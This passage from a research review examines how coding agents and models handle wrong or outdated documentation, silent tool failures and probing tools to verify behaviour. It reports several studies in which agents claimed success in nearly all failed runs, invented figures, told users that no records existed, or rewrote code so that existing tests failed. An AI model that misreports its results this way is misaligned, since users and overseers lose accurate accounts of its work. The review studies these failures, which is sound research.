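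The procedure favoured this outcome. Claude could revise each test up to five times after its first attempt to make it pass on the given code, so a test that correctly exposed the fault counted as a failed attempt. Charoosaei and colleagues followed the practice of existing test-writing tools, which makes the result realistic, but it doesn't cleanly measure what the model would have written on its own. The comparison of 14% with 25% is better evidence of that.

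At the end of each project's recorded history, between 83% and 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so, and most of the rest no longer did because developers had rewritten the faulty code. A test of this kind for export would require export(1000) to return 100 rows. It would accurately record what the server does, but it would fail when the maintainers fixed the cap.

### Why the two sets of results can both be true

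Each type of experiment can detect only one of the two errors. When a model is asked what the code outputs, the code determines the right answer, so only the comments can mislead it. When it is asked what the code should do, only faulty code can mislead it. A model that usually answers the question asked but sometimes mixes up the two sources will therefore look biased towards text in the first type of experiment and towards code in the second.

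Both types of experiment included GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, and each model made both errors. When the models answered directly, general false comments lowered their output prediction scores by 20 and 18 points. Faulty code lowered their scores by between 6 and 16 points when they judged expected results. The materials were too different to compare the sizes of these drops, but neither model had a fixed preference for text or for code.

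It also matters how specific the text is. A comment that gives a wrong return value is easy to check by tracing the program, and step-by-step reasoning removed more than half of the loss it caused. A vague claim that a loop is unimportant gives a model little to check, and reasoning removed much less of the loss from such claims. Vague documentation is a problem for tests too. A docstring that gives the limit as 1,000 rows shows that a result of 100 is wrong, but one that says export returns "the requested customers" might not.

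Even a definite specification has limited effect. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models wrote better tests when they had an explicit description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults, but the tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that when a model writes a docstring by summarising faulty code, the docstring still derives from that code. Such a docstring adds no independent information.

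Names can supply some of what a docstring leaves out. The test name shouldThrowForExistingPath, for example, describes part of the intended behaviour. When Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the names of tests and variables with meaningless ones, GPT-4o mini's accuracy in judging expected results fell by up to 15 points.

Models also seem to rely more on text when the code is hard to trace. When models answered directly, comments with wrong answers lowered their scores by an average of 7 points on the short functions and 18 on the LeetCode solutions. For export, a model given the function but not the settings file can't find the cap, so the docstring's figure of 1,000 would be the only one available.

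A better experiment would show a model one function with its docstring, then test it on both how many rows export(1000) returns from a large table and how many it should return. The right answers are 100 and 1,000. A model that answered 1,000 to both questions would be following the documentation, and one that answered 100 to both would be following the code. None of these studies used both questions on the same conflict.

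### New documentation and stored knowledge

Often the prompt contains documentation but no code, and the documentation conflicts with what the model learned in training. Ashik and colleagues measured how well documentation overcomes such knowledge, using 270 changes to Python libraries: 128 modified functions, 97 new ones and 45 that developers had withdrawn or planned to withdraw.

With only a short description of the change, the eleven older models adopted it in 75% of their outputs. Adding the function's full documentation raised that share to 93%. Among the outputs that adopted it, the share that ran without an error rose from 43% to 66%. The share of all outputs that both adopted the change and ran therefore roughly doubled, from 32% to 62%.

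Modified functions were the hardest for models. Even with documentation, 87% of the generated code adopted the change, and 58% of that code ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what a model has already learned.

Models adopted new functions more often than modified ones, 97% of the time. They had no old version of these functions to remember, so this fits the explanation that stored knowledge may make a model overlook a change. But only 64% of the code that adopted new functions ran. The rate for modified functions was lower, nearly all because of CodeLlama 13B, whose code for them ran 14% of the time. Without that model, the average is about 63% for both groups, so most of the crashes probably have causes other than stored knowledge.

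Overall, 66% of the models' code ran, rising to about 74% when the models were asked to reason first and then check their code against the documentation. Such a check helps only if the documentation is right, as it was in this study. A model that had learned the actual cap on export from forum posts might abandon it after reading a manual that is wrong about the cap. Out-of-date instruction files can mislead agents in the same way.

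### A manual against several bug reports

A model that searches the web before answering may find several texts that disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* tested how the source of each text affects the choice. Thirteen open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, read two tables that differed in one invented fact, such as a person's date of birth. They then had to choose one version. The researchers compared each model's choice with and without named sources:

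preference for A's source = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

The subtraction removes any liking the model had for one of the values or for its place in the prompt.

Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media users. The sources didn't include a software manual, but a manual resembles the institutional sources, and a bug report usually comes from an individual. If one manual contradicted one bug report, these models would therefore probably favour the manual. The preference for formal styles in training also suggests this.

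Repetition changed the result. The researchers set a government source against the weakest type, social media users, and presented the users' version in three ways:

| Social media version | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 |
| One table naming two users | 6 |

All 13 models switched to the social media version when given two tables, even if both tables came from the same user. They kept their preference for the government when given one table that named two users.

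Five separate reports that export stops at 100 rows might therefore outweigh the manual, but so might one user's report repeated five times. If a maintainer merged the five reports into a single issue and noted that five people had the problem, the evidence would be just as good but could have much less effect on the model. Repetition can also favour the manual. If a search returned the reference page and two tutorials copied from it, the model would see the figure of 1,000 three times.

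In these experiments, the effect was only about 4 points larger when a second user repeated a report than when the same user repeated it, so the models hardly distinguished independent reports from copies. The experiments tested text in a prompt, so models may treat copies differently when they learn from them in training.

Telling models to consider each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Further training worked better. Training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%. With bug reports, though, a model that learns to disregard repeated claims may also disregard five people who each found the same fault.

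The experiment also gave the models two equally plausible values, with only the sources' names as a reason to prefer one, and made them choose without reasoning first. A good bug report includes the exact call and its output, which are better evidence than a username. A model that reasons about that evidence might give the report more weight than these results suggest.

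## What happens when an agent acts on documentation that is wrong?

Unlike a model answering questions, an agent with a faulty manual for export(limit) can call the function and look at the result. How much this helps depends on the kind of failure. In a loud failure, a wrong path, command or parameter raises an error, while in a silent failure the call succeeds but returns the wrong thing, as export(1000) does.

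### Loud and silent failures

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tampered with the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, while the models worked through 24 multi-step tasks. Some faults raised an explicit error, such as a timeout or an unknown parameter. Others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value.

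The 58.8% figure overstates how many wrong values the agents caught, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. If the same rate of false alarms applied throughout, the agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values. Asking two of the models to check each result made no difference.

Failing to notice a wrong value did little damage in this experiment. Tasks with a wrong value ended in the expected state about as often as two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state. But each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally, whereas export would cut off every large request.

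Whether a mistaken call raises an error depends partly on how the API publishes its rules. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues sent slightly wrong values to commercial APIs from 27 vendors. When the rule for a parameter was in the API's schema (its machine-readable description), all 111 calls raised an error. When the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from a gateway that checked calls against the schema before passing them on. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company that runs this gateway. Such a check wouldn't help with export if the schema repeated the wrong limit, because 1,000 would be allowed.

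### Outdated instruction files

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code start each session by reading an instruction file, usually called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that covers how to test the project, where its code is and which conventions to follow. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied three outdated lines from real projects. In each case, the maintainers had moved files but left the old path in the instruction file through at least two later edits. One line gave a command for running tests, one a procedure for adding a component, and one the location of some code.

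The team planted small bugs in the projects and asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to fix them. The experiment had 22 tasks and 732 runs. The conditions differed only in the outdated line, which the team left in place, corrected or removed. The table shows how many runs used the old path.

| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
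| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Code location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

Agents followed a wrong line of documentation when their task led them to it. Every fix in the test-command project ended with running the tests, so agents nearly always tried the documented command. For the procedure, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. None of the tasks in the code-location project required the file that had moved, so the zeros in that row aren't evidence that agents can recognise a wrong location.

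The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so the testing program found no tests and exited with an error. But the agents had passed the output through a second command to shorten it, and the system reported success because the second command had worked. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code flagged none of these calls as errors. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the bug fix ran no tests.

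Even so, the agents fixed the bug in 242 of the 244 runs with an outdated line, compared with 240 of 244 with a corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected extra effort only in Sonnet's runs with an outdated test command, which typically took 7.8 tool calls instead of 5.8. They treat this result as exploratory because it doesn't hold up after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 then found the current one. This took a median of two calls, and most agents did it by searching the project. Agents told the user about the outdated path in only 21 of the 133 final reports. Sonnet mentioned the missing test folder in 17 of 20 runs where the bug report named the faulty function, usually after running into the problem while checking the fix. It didn't mention the folder in any of the 20 runs where it ran into the problem earlier, while reproducing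 the bug. No agent corrected the instruction file or suggested doing so. This was reasonable because the prompt asked only for a bug fix, but it leaves the wrong line in place for the next agent.

An agent will notice that a path is outdated when it tries to use it, but it may not notice that a convention is outdated. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print for messages while every module used logging. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, and OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, then added a feature to each project.

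The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

It's debatable whether following the file was a mistake, because an instruction to use print reads like a specification, which by Turner's distinction the code should match. After Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. So the agents could evidently tell what the code did, but gave the file priority. Xu and Wu attribute this to agents being trained to rank instructions above text returned by tools, which protects them from malicious commands hidden in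 files and web pages.

### Flawed skills

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. Some were conflicts between documentation and code, and others were between two documents or between the skill and the software it needed. They argue that the number of inconsistencies is a poor guide to how much harm they do.

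To measure the harm, they built 49 tasks whose most direct solution ran into one of the inconsistencies. Three models attempted each task three times without the skill, three times with the flawed skill and three times with a repaired version. The scores below are the average share of automatic checks passed.

| Model | No skill | Flawed skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.877 |
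| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.498 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.893 |

All three models did better with a skill whose instructions contained an error than with no skill. Fixing the error helped Haiku about six times as much as DeepSeek, although both models read the skill in nearly every run.

Fan and colleagues paired each of the 441 runs that used a flawed skill with a run that used the repaired version. In 97 pairs (22%), the agent followed the inconsistency and failed a check that it passed with the repaired skill. In 155 (35%), it ran into the inconsistency but still passed the relevant checks. In most of the others, it failed with both versions or never used the faulty part.

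Agents did worst when the documentation described something the code didn't do. These cases accounted for 41 of the 97 failures. On these tasks, Haiku followed the false description in 50% of runs and DeepSeek in 22%. A manual that says a function returns 1,000 rows when it returns only 100 has the same kind of error.

Fan and colleagues report that all the benefit of repairing the skills came from the 97 pairs in which the agent had followed the inconsistency. This is partly true by definition, because they counted a run as following the inconsistency only if the repaired skill turned a failed check into a pass. The difference between models is better evidence that the same error can be more or less harmful. The 22% share is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, since these tasks were designed to steer agents towards the faulty part.

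### Wrong results that look right

*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026), an account of building a multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, gives a more realistic example of a silent failure. Vasilopoulos kept 34 specification documents for the agents to consult. One, about combat, still described data fields that newer code had replaced. An agent that relied on it wrote code that used a deprecated path for damage calculations. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only during testing in the same session. Vasilopoulos then had to diagnose it by hand.

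This report covers one project, was written by its only developer, and makes no causal claims. It mentions at least two conflicts of this kind in 283 sessions, but there may have been others that nobody noticed. It also describes a successful case, in which agents consulted the specification for saving games in 74 sessions and the project had no bugs related to saving. Keeping all the documents up to date took one to two hours a week.

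Tests exposed the combat error, but an agent querying an outside service may have only the response to show whether its query was wrong. Li and colleagues asked models to find people in a commercial database by department. The department field had at least 18 permitted values, but the documentation gave only one, "executive", as an example. Reasonable guesses such as "engineering" returned no rows and a success code.

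In 94 runs, the agent ended with no rows. It had tried another value in only 11 of them, and never found a permitted one. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no such people existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12% it invented a figure. In another run, the agent dropped the filter and got more than 42 million rows.

The documentation in this case was incomplete rather than false, and export's 100 rows would look less suspicious than an empty result.

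### Missing documentation

Leaving out documentation altogether can do little harm. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write complete descriptions for 551 tools, then tested agents on 212 tasks with some or all of the descriptions removed. Without any descriptions, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 64.9% to 62.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 62.0% to 56.9%. All nine models' rates fell by between 2.5 and 6.3 percentage points. These models are now old, but the small losses suggest that they could infer most of what they needed from the names of tools and parameters.

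An agent can't always tell from a name what a value means, such as whether a task with priority 1 is the most or the least urgent. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave six newer models documentation that stated the range of such a number but not its meaning. Agents succeeded in 63% of tasks when they had no previous experience of the tool, and in 100% after using it successfully once. But if the meaning had silently changed since that earlier use, they succeeded in only 23%.

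Even with complete, correct documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the type of change, compared with 88% to 100% for agents with no experience. In one example, a calendar service had renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". The agent's tool definition listed the new name, but the agent used the old one from its previous call. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and created an event with no participants.

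Agents reported success in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation. In at most 6% of the runs with experience, they searched the documentation before making their first change. An agent that trusts an earlier success instead of checking the documentation can therefore cause a silent failure even when the documentation is right.

### What agents do after an error

Even after a visible error, coding agents seldom turn to documentation. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) analysed 557 real coding sessions that developers had shared. They found 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or a tool error, and recorded what the agent did first in response:

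| First move | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | 631 | 31.0% |
| Retried the same action | 404 | 19.9% |
| No recovery action soon after | 318 | 15.6% |
| Edited directly | 312 | 15.3% |
| Searched the code | 251 | 12.3% |
| Read documentation | 109 | 5.4% |
| Asked the user | 9 | 0.4% |

Reading code is a sensible response to wrong documentation, since the code determines what the program does. Retrying may help after a timeout, but it won't fix a wrong path.

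Agents mostly used documentation during routine work. They did so on their own initiative in 70.2% of cases, after a failure in 7.5%, and on a user's instruction in most of the rest. These figures include writing documentation. When only consultation is counted, 62.5% of cases were on the agent's own initiative and 9.7% followed a failure. An agent is therefore likely to read a wrong statement before it sees any sign of trouble.

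The agent may also take a while to discover the mistake. Agents ran a test within three actions of consulting documentation only 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% at other points in the same sessions. The difference remained after Gao and Chen adjusted for the stage of the work, so it probably didn't arise only because agents read documentation when there was little to test.

The study covers only files in the project, so it misses documentation websites, code comments and instruction files that load automatically. Agents may therefore have relied on documentation more than these figures indicate. The study also didn't assess whether the documentation was correct.

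### Wrong documents and stored knowledge

These experiments show that wrong descriptions in an agent's input cause errors, but they provide little evidence about whether its stored knowledge is biased. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed the line with the outdated test command, use of the old path fell from 78 runs to one, so the errors came from the instruction file rather than from what the models already knew. Agents still tried the old folder in 20 runs after the team removed the procedure, but the team attributes this to guesses based on how the code was organised.

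Xu and Wu tested each pair of conventions in both directions, which ruled out the similar explanation that agents were following preferences learned in training. Some instruction files specified print where the code used logging, and others specified logging where the code used print. A preference for logging would have made agents follow the file in some projects and the code in others, so it can't explain why they followed the file 90% of the time.

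Stored knowledge probably had more influence where the documentation left a gap. When Xu and colleagues didn't tell agents how a calendar numbered its months, inexperienced agents succeeded every time if January was 1 but only 40% of the time if it was 0. The agents seem to have relied on the usual convention. But that is an assumption about months in general, so the result doesn't show that the models had learned any tool's documentation better than its behaviour.

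To test the hypothesis's last link, researchers would need a function whose faulty documentation was in the training text but not in the agent's input. They could ask the agent to copy a table of 640 customers with `export`, once from memory and once with a corrected reference page. From memory, the agent might request 1,000 rows and treat the 100 it received as the whole table. If it then exported the table in batches when given the corrected page, its stored knowledge would be a plausible cause of the error. As with the index, researchers would also need correctly documented functions for comparison, to rule out a lucky guess.

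## How can an agent find out what a tool really does?

An agent that doubts a tool's documentation can run a probe, a call or experiment that tests how the tool behaves before the agent relies on it. One well-chosen probe would expose the 100-row cap on export(limit). But testing every documented statement would take longer than most tasks, so the agent has to choose which ones to test.

### When a probe is worth making

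A simple rule compares the cost of a probe with the loss it would prevent on average. Suppose the documentation is wrong with probability p, the probe detects the error with probability q, an undetected error costs L, and the probe costs c. The probe is worth making when

pqL > c

For example, suppose an incomplete customer export takes 50 minutes to fix, and a 2-minute probe catches such errors 90% of the time. The agent should then probe when p is above 2 / (0.9 × 50), or 4.4%.

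Shi and colleagues found a 9.9% rate of mismatches among MCP tools, which is above this threshold. Duan and colleagues found a 0.6% rate of confirmed bugs in popular Python libraries, which is well below it. The second rate is only a lower bound, but the gap suggests that an agent should test an unfamiliar MCP tool more readily than a NumPy function.

Storing the result lowers the threshold. If ten later tasks would each run into the same error, one 2-minute probe could prevent ten 50-minute losses, so it saves time on average when p is above 0.44%.

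The calculation changes when a call can't be undone. Suppose a function called purge should delete only inactive customers, and a wrong deletion would take 5,000 minutes to repair. A 2-minute probe would be worthwhile at almost any level of doubt, but calling purge on the live table could itself cause that loss, so the agent needs a copy of the table to test on. If the copy takes an hour to set up, the threshold is 60 / (0.9 × 5,000), or 1.3%, and q may be lower than 0.9 because a copy doesn't always behave like the live system. If nobody could restore the data, requiring a safe test or a person's approval every time makes more sense than estimating L.

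The rule also needs an estimate of p, which models are bad at making. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies the choice between checking and acting in a game where one of several boxes holds a prize. The player can guess a box immediately or check one first, but each check multiplies the prize by γ, a number below 1. With two boxes, one check reveals where the prize is, so the player should guess without checking only when the chance of being right is above γ, or 90% if γ = 0.9. Even a small model, Qwen3-8B, could play well when the prompt gave it the probabilities.

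On questions about obscure facts, however, a model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. Adjusting that confidence using the model's results on other questions reduced the gap to 3 points.

Ding and colleagues also gave agents data files to load without telling them the format, such as which character separated the columns. The file's name suggested each detail, but the most likely format was right only about 67% of the time. Agents could test one detail for a small penalty, or run their code and risk a failure. They chose better when given odds estimated by a small separate model than when they had only been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. For documentation, the odds could come from a record of how often a project's manual or a server's tool descriptions had been wrong.

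### From trial calls to new documentation

*LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024) describes an early system in which a model explored each new API within a fixed budget of calls and remembered what had worked. DRAFT, another system from 2024, used such experience to rewrite the tool's documentation. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLAY2PROMPT*, built on this work with a procedure that makes the calls before inventing any tasks for them:

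1. A language model reads the existing documentation and tries calls until some succeed, using the error messages to correct itself.
2. For each successful call, it writes a user request that the call would answer.
3. It rewrites the documentation several times and keeps the version that best helps a model handle those requests.
4. The agent receives the new documentation and some of the examples.

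The team tested Play2Prompt on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which measures whether models call functions correctly. It raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B from 85.9% to 92.9%, and GPT-4o's from 92.4% to 94.9%. It also made up for missing parameter descriptions. When the team randomly removed half of them, GPT-3.5 scored 77.8% without Play2Prompt and 87.3% with it. That is about the same as the 87.0% it scored with all the descriptions and no trial calls.

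Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, object that DRAFT and Play2Prompt test each tool in isolation. Some behaviour appears only when an agent uses several tools in sequence, and testing a whole library in advance wastes calls on tools that the agent never needs. Their own system, ToolObserver, learns from attempts at complete tasks:

1. Explore: the agent attempts tasks with the current tool descriptions, while the system records every call and response.
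2. Reflect: a second model, the editor, reads these records in batches and looks for patterns in what succeeded and failed.
3. Rewrite: the editor drafts new descriptions from each batch, then merges the drafts, keeping only claims that recur across batches.

The cycle then repeats with the new descriptions. If a tool first appears during the task itself, the editor works from one attempt at a time and doesn't see the correct answer.

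One part of the benchmark takes simple BFCL functions, replaces their names with meaningless ones and deletes their documentation. GPT-5 completed 80% of these tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt used 7.5 times as many tokens on exploration. In an easier version, the agents had a description of each function but no information about its parameters. They called the functions without arguments and completed none of the tasks. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, compared with 95% for agents that had full, correct documentation.

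The other tasks were harder. In one, the agent played chess by choosing among tools that each specialised in a different phase of the game, and the score is how often it chose the best tool. In the others, it looked for obscure facts with search tools that covered different subjects. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Task | Original descriptions | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
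| Chess tools | 23.5% | 35.8% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Specialised search tools | 18.1% | 17.9% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Specialised and general search tools | 21.8% | 15.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

In chess, ToolObserver recovered less than half of the improvement that correct descriptions would have given, and in the last row it recovered almost none. In both kinds of task, its editor could also compare practice attempts with the correct answers, which an agent usually doesn't have.

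All these tools had missing or vague documentation. An agent with a blank description has an obvious reason to experiment, but an agent whose manual gives a limit of 1,000 rows seems to have the answer already. The results therefore show that agents can learn undocumented behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about whether agents would test a definite statement that is false.

### Raw responses or rewritten descriptions

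A rewritten description can leave out a detail that later matters. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this risk by showing agents what the tools returned. Before any task, a model reads the documentation, proposes things to test, and works through 80 short sessions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its calls can't affect real data. The system, LTP, stores each call with its raw response. At each step of a task, LTP adds up to three relevant responses, totaling at most 1,800 characters, to the agent's input. It never shows the agent failed calls, because the agent might copy them.

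On 800 multi-turn BFCL tasks, LTP raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 41.75% to 49.75%. It used 9% more tokens, including those used for probing. Three repetitions with newly collected responses gave an average gain of 6.3 points. GLM-5.3 gained 4.5 points and Qwen3.5-397B only 1.6. With the extra text from LTP, DeepSeek solved 121 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 58 that it had solved.

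Mao and colleagues held the amount of added text constant and varied its content to find out what was helping. Showing DeepSeek the recorded calls without their responses was no better than showing it nothing. Adding the responses raised its score by 3.6 points. Faithful summaries of the responses scored within 0.25 points of the raw text. But short notes that the model had written while probing did much worse, scoring 7.3 points below the raw responses on Qwen3-8B. Rewriting seems to be harmless as long as it keeps the details, but using the raw responses avoids paying for a model to rewrite them.

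Play2Prompt's results also favour concrete observations. Fang and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks, giving them rewritten documentation, example calls, or both. The examples helped more than the rewritten documentation in five of the six comparisons, and the models did best with both in all six.

It's less clear that an agent needs observations when its documentation is accurate. EasyTool, which condenses existing documentation and never calls the tools, reached 48.4% on the same BFCL tasks. That score was not statistically different from LTP's, although EasyTool used nearly twice as many tokens. So clearer wording may help about as much as real responses on such tasks. But a method that only rewords the manual for export would repeat the limit of 1,000.

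### Gaps, errors and stated intentions

Other systems differ mainly in how they decide what to test. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ZhuLong*, built an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software, whose APIs often have incomplete documentation and seldom appear in public training text. Before users give the system any tasks, an exploring agent reads each API's documentation and looks for gaps, such as a number with no stated range. It turns each gap into a question, such as whether a function accepts an empty list, and writes a short test script to answer it. It then adds the answers to the documentation.

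The team tested ZhuLong on 158 scripting tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the agent could use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No documentation search and no running of code | 23.6% |
| Documentation search | 32.3% |
| Search and the explorer's additions | 37.3% |
| Search and running its code | 75.3% |
| All three | 78.5% |

Running code during the task mattered far more than exploring beforehand. Once the agent could run its code, it completed only five more tasks with the explorer's additions than without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The additions did reduce tool calls per attempt by 22%.

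The explorer also missed some silent failures. In one task, the agent had to delete some shapes from a chip design and passed an ordinary Python list to the function that selects them. The call raised no error but didn't select the shapes properly. The next call, which should have deleted them, failed with a message that didn't mention the list. The agent ran its code five more times but changed only its own test code. Of the 21 scripts that ran but failed, 12 had broken an undocumented requirement or misused an API in a similar way.

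An agent can also wait for something to go wrong instead of looking for gaps. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents call tools by writing code. After every ten tasks, a model collects the errors, the code that caused them and the original descriptions, then writes a note of one or two sentences for each affected method. Later agents see these notes with the documentation.

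Across 100 tasks, the notes reduced API errors from about 181 to 94, but the success rate was 80.3% with them and 81.8% without. The agents could probably have recovered from most of these errors without the notes. The team also warns that a wrong note may persist and mislead later agents.

SpecProbe starts from what the documentation promises. Zhang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *SpecProbe*, turn a description into a postcondition, a statement that must be true after a function has run. One Java function in their study should "consume" a quoted string, which implies that the program's reading position moves forward. In one branch of the code, a bug left the position unchanged, although the returned text looked correct. SpecProbe handles such a case in four steps:

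1. A language model reads the description and some of the surrounding code, then writes a check.
2. The check records the reading position before the function runs.
3. After the function runs, the check records the position again and tests whether it has increased.
4. SpecProbe inserts the check into the program and runs the existing tests.

If the check fails, the description, the code or the check itself must be wrong, and a developer has to decide which. If it passes, that is evidence that the description and the code agree, but only for the tested inputs.

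SpecProbe exposed 80 of 726 historical bugs, or 11%. The researchers used the developers' later fixes to choose which functions to check, so someone who didn't know where the bug was would probably find fewer. The main difficulty is writing a correct check. SpecProbe's small model scored 43.0% for check accuracy and GPT-4o scored 45.3%, but given several tries, the small model wrote at least one correct check for over 80% of the functions.

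Konstantinou and colleagues found that faulty code can lead a model that writes tests from it to expect faulty results. Checks based on the tool's description can catch these faults because they test for the documented behavior.

### Which call reveals the cap?

The value of q in the rule for probing depends on which call the agent makes. Suppose it can choose between several tables whose sizes it knows:

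| Call | Rows in the table | Rows expected from the documentation | Rows returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| export(50) | 640 | 50 | 50 |
| export(1000) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| export(1000) | 640 | 640 | 100 |
| export(1000) | 5,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The first two calls can't reveal the cap, no matter how often the agent repeats them. Their q is zero, so they aren't worth making, however little effort they take. But a cautious tester might try them first, because small requests and small tables are quick and safe.

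The last two calls both reveal the cap, but the one on the larger table is a better test. If export stopped at 700 rows instead of 100, the call on the 640-customer table would return every row and seem to confirm the documentation. To test a stated maximum, the agent needs to request that maximum from a table with at least that many rows.

The agent also needs to know how many rows to expect. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a result of 100 rows is the whole customer table or only part of it. It could check with a separate function that counts the customers. Without one, it could export the customers one month at a time. If January returns 80 and February 75, the table has more than 100 customers, and the single large export left some out.

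One surprising result doesn't identify the cause. For example, the agent's account may have permission to see only part of the table. Calling export(100) and export(101) would help, since both would return 100 rows if the tool had a cap of 100. The monthly exports would also help, because a limit on what the account can see would keep their total at 100.

None of the researchers tested their systems on a case like this, but the designs suggest where each might go wrong. I-PTC would write no note, because the call raises no error. ZhuLong's explorer looks mainly for gaps in documentation, and the documentation for export has none here. Play2Prompt might take the successful call, invent a request for the whole customer list, and record the 100 rows as the right answer.

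LTP's sandbox sessions might include a call to export(1000) on a large table, but the 100 customer records it returned would probably exceed LTP's 1,800-character limit. The agent would then see at most an excerpt and couldn't tell how many rows came back. A summary saying that export returned 100 of 640 rows would be more useful than the raw response. ToolObserver's editor could write such a summary if it detected that 100 rows was too few.

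SpecProbe's approach fits the problem best. The documentation implies that the number of rows returned should equal the requested limit, the table's size or 1,000, whichever is smallest. An agent could check this after each call without seeing the server's code. On the table of 640 customers, export(1000) should return 640 rows but doesn't, so the check would fail.

### Results that agents ignore

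A probe helps only if the agent acts on what it finds. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to unexpected useful information by planting complete solutions in their working environments. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (real software bugs), the solution was a file called solution.sh. In AppWorld, where agents manage emails, calendars and other everyday apps, it was a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution.

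The three models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Command A Reasoning trained on similar tasks:

| Benchmark | Runs in which agents saw the solution | Runs in which agents used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | under 7% |

The researchers counted a solution as used if the agent merely opened the file or called the command. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the help text in 97.5% of runs but called the command in 0.5%.

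Engländer and colleagues had another model review the agents' reasoning in runs where they saw the solution but didn't use it. The review found no case in which an agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, though an agent might have good reason to suspect that a file like this was a trap or a way of cheating. In most of these runs, the agent never mentioned the solution. Agents did much better when the solution was in the user's request, so they were able to understand it.

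More reasoning helped agents use the planted solution on some tasks. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest, but on AppWorld it almost never did at any setting. Telling agents to explore before acting improved their results on the ordinary benchmarks by an average of 2.6 points. Giving them a dedicated file-editing tool helped them solve more tasks but made them less likely to look at the planted solution. The team also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents respond to what they found, and none worked.

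These models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and a planted solution differs from the result of a probe. An agent that calls export(1000) to test whether the limit is real is looking for the answer, so it should be less likely to overlook it. The greater danger is that an agent makes the same call as part of its work, receives exactly 100 rows, and carries on. LTP reduces a related problem by showing the agent old results when it has to choose its next call.

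### When the tool changes

A probe shows what a tool did at one moment. In *Experience Rot*, Xu and colleagues found that agents often fail when they rely on what they learned about a tool before it silently changed. To test this, they built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail.

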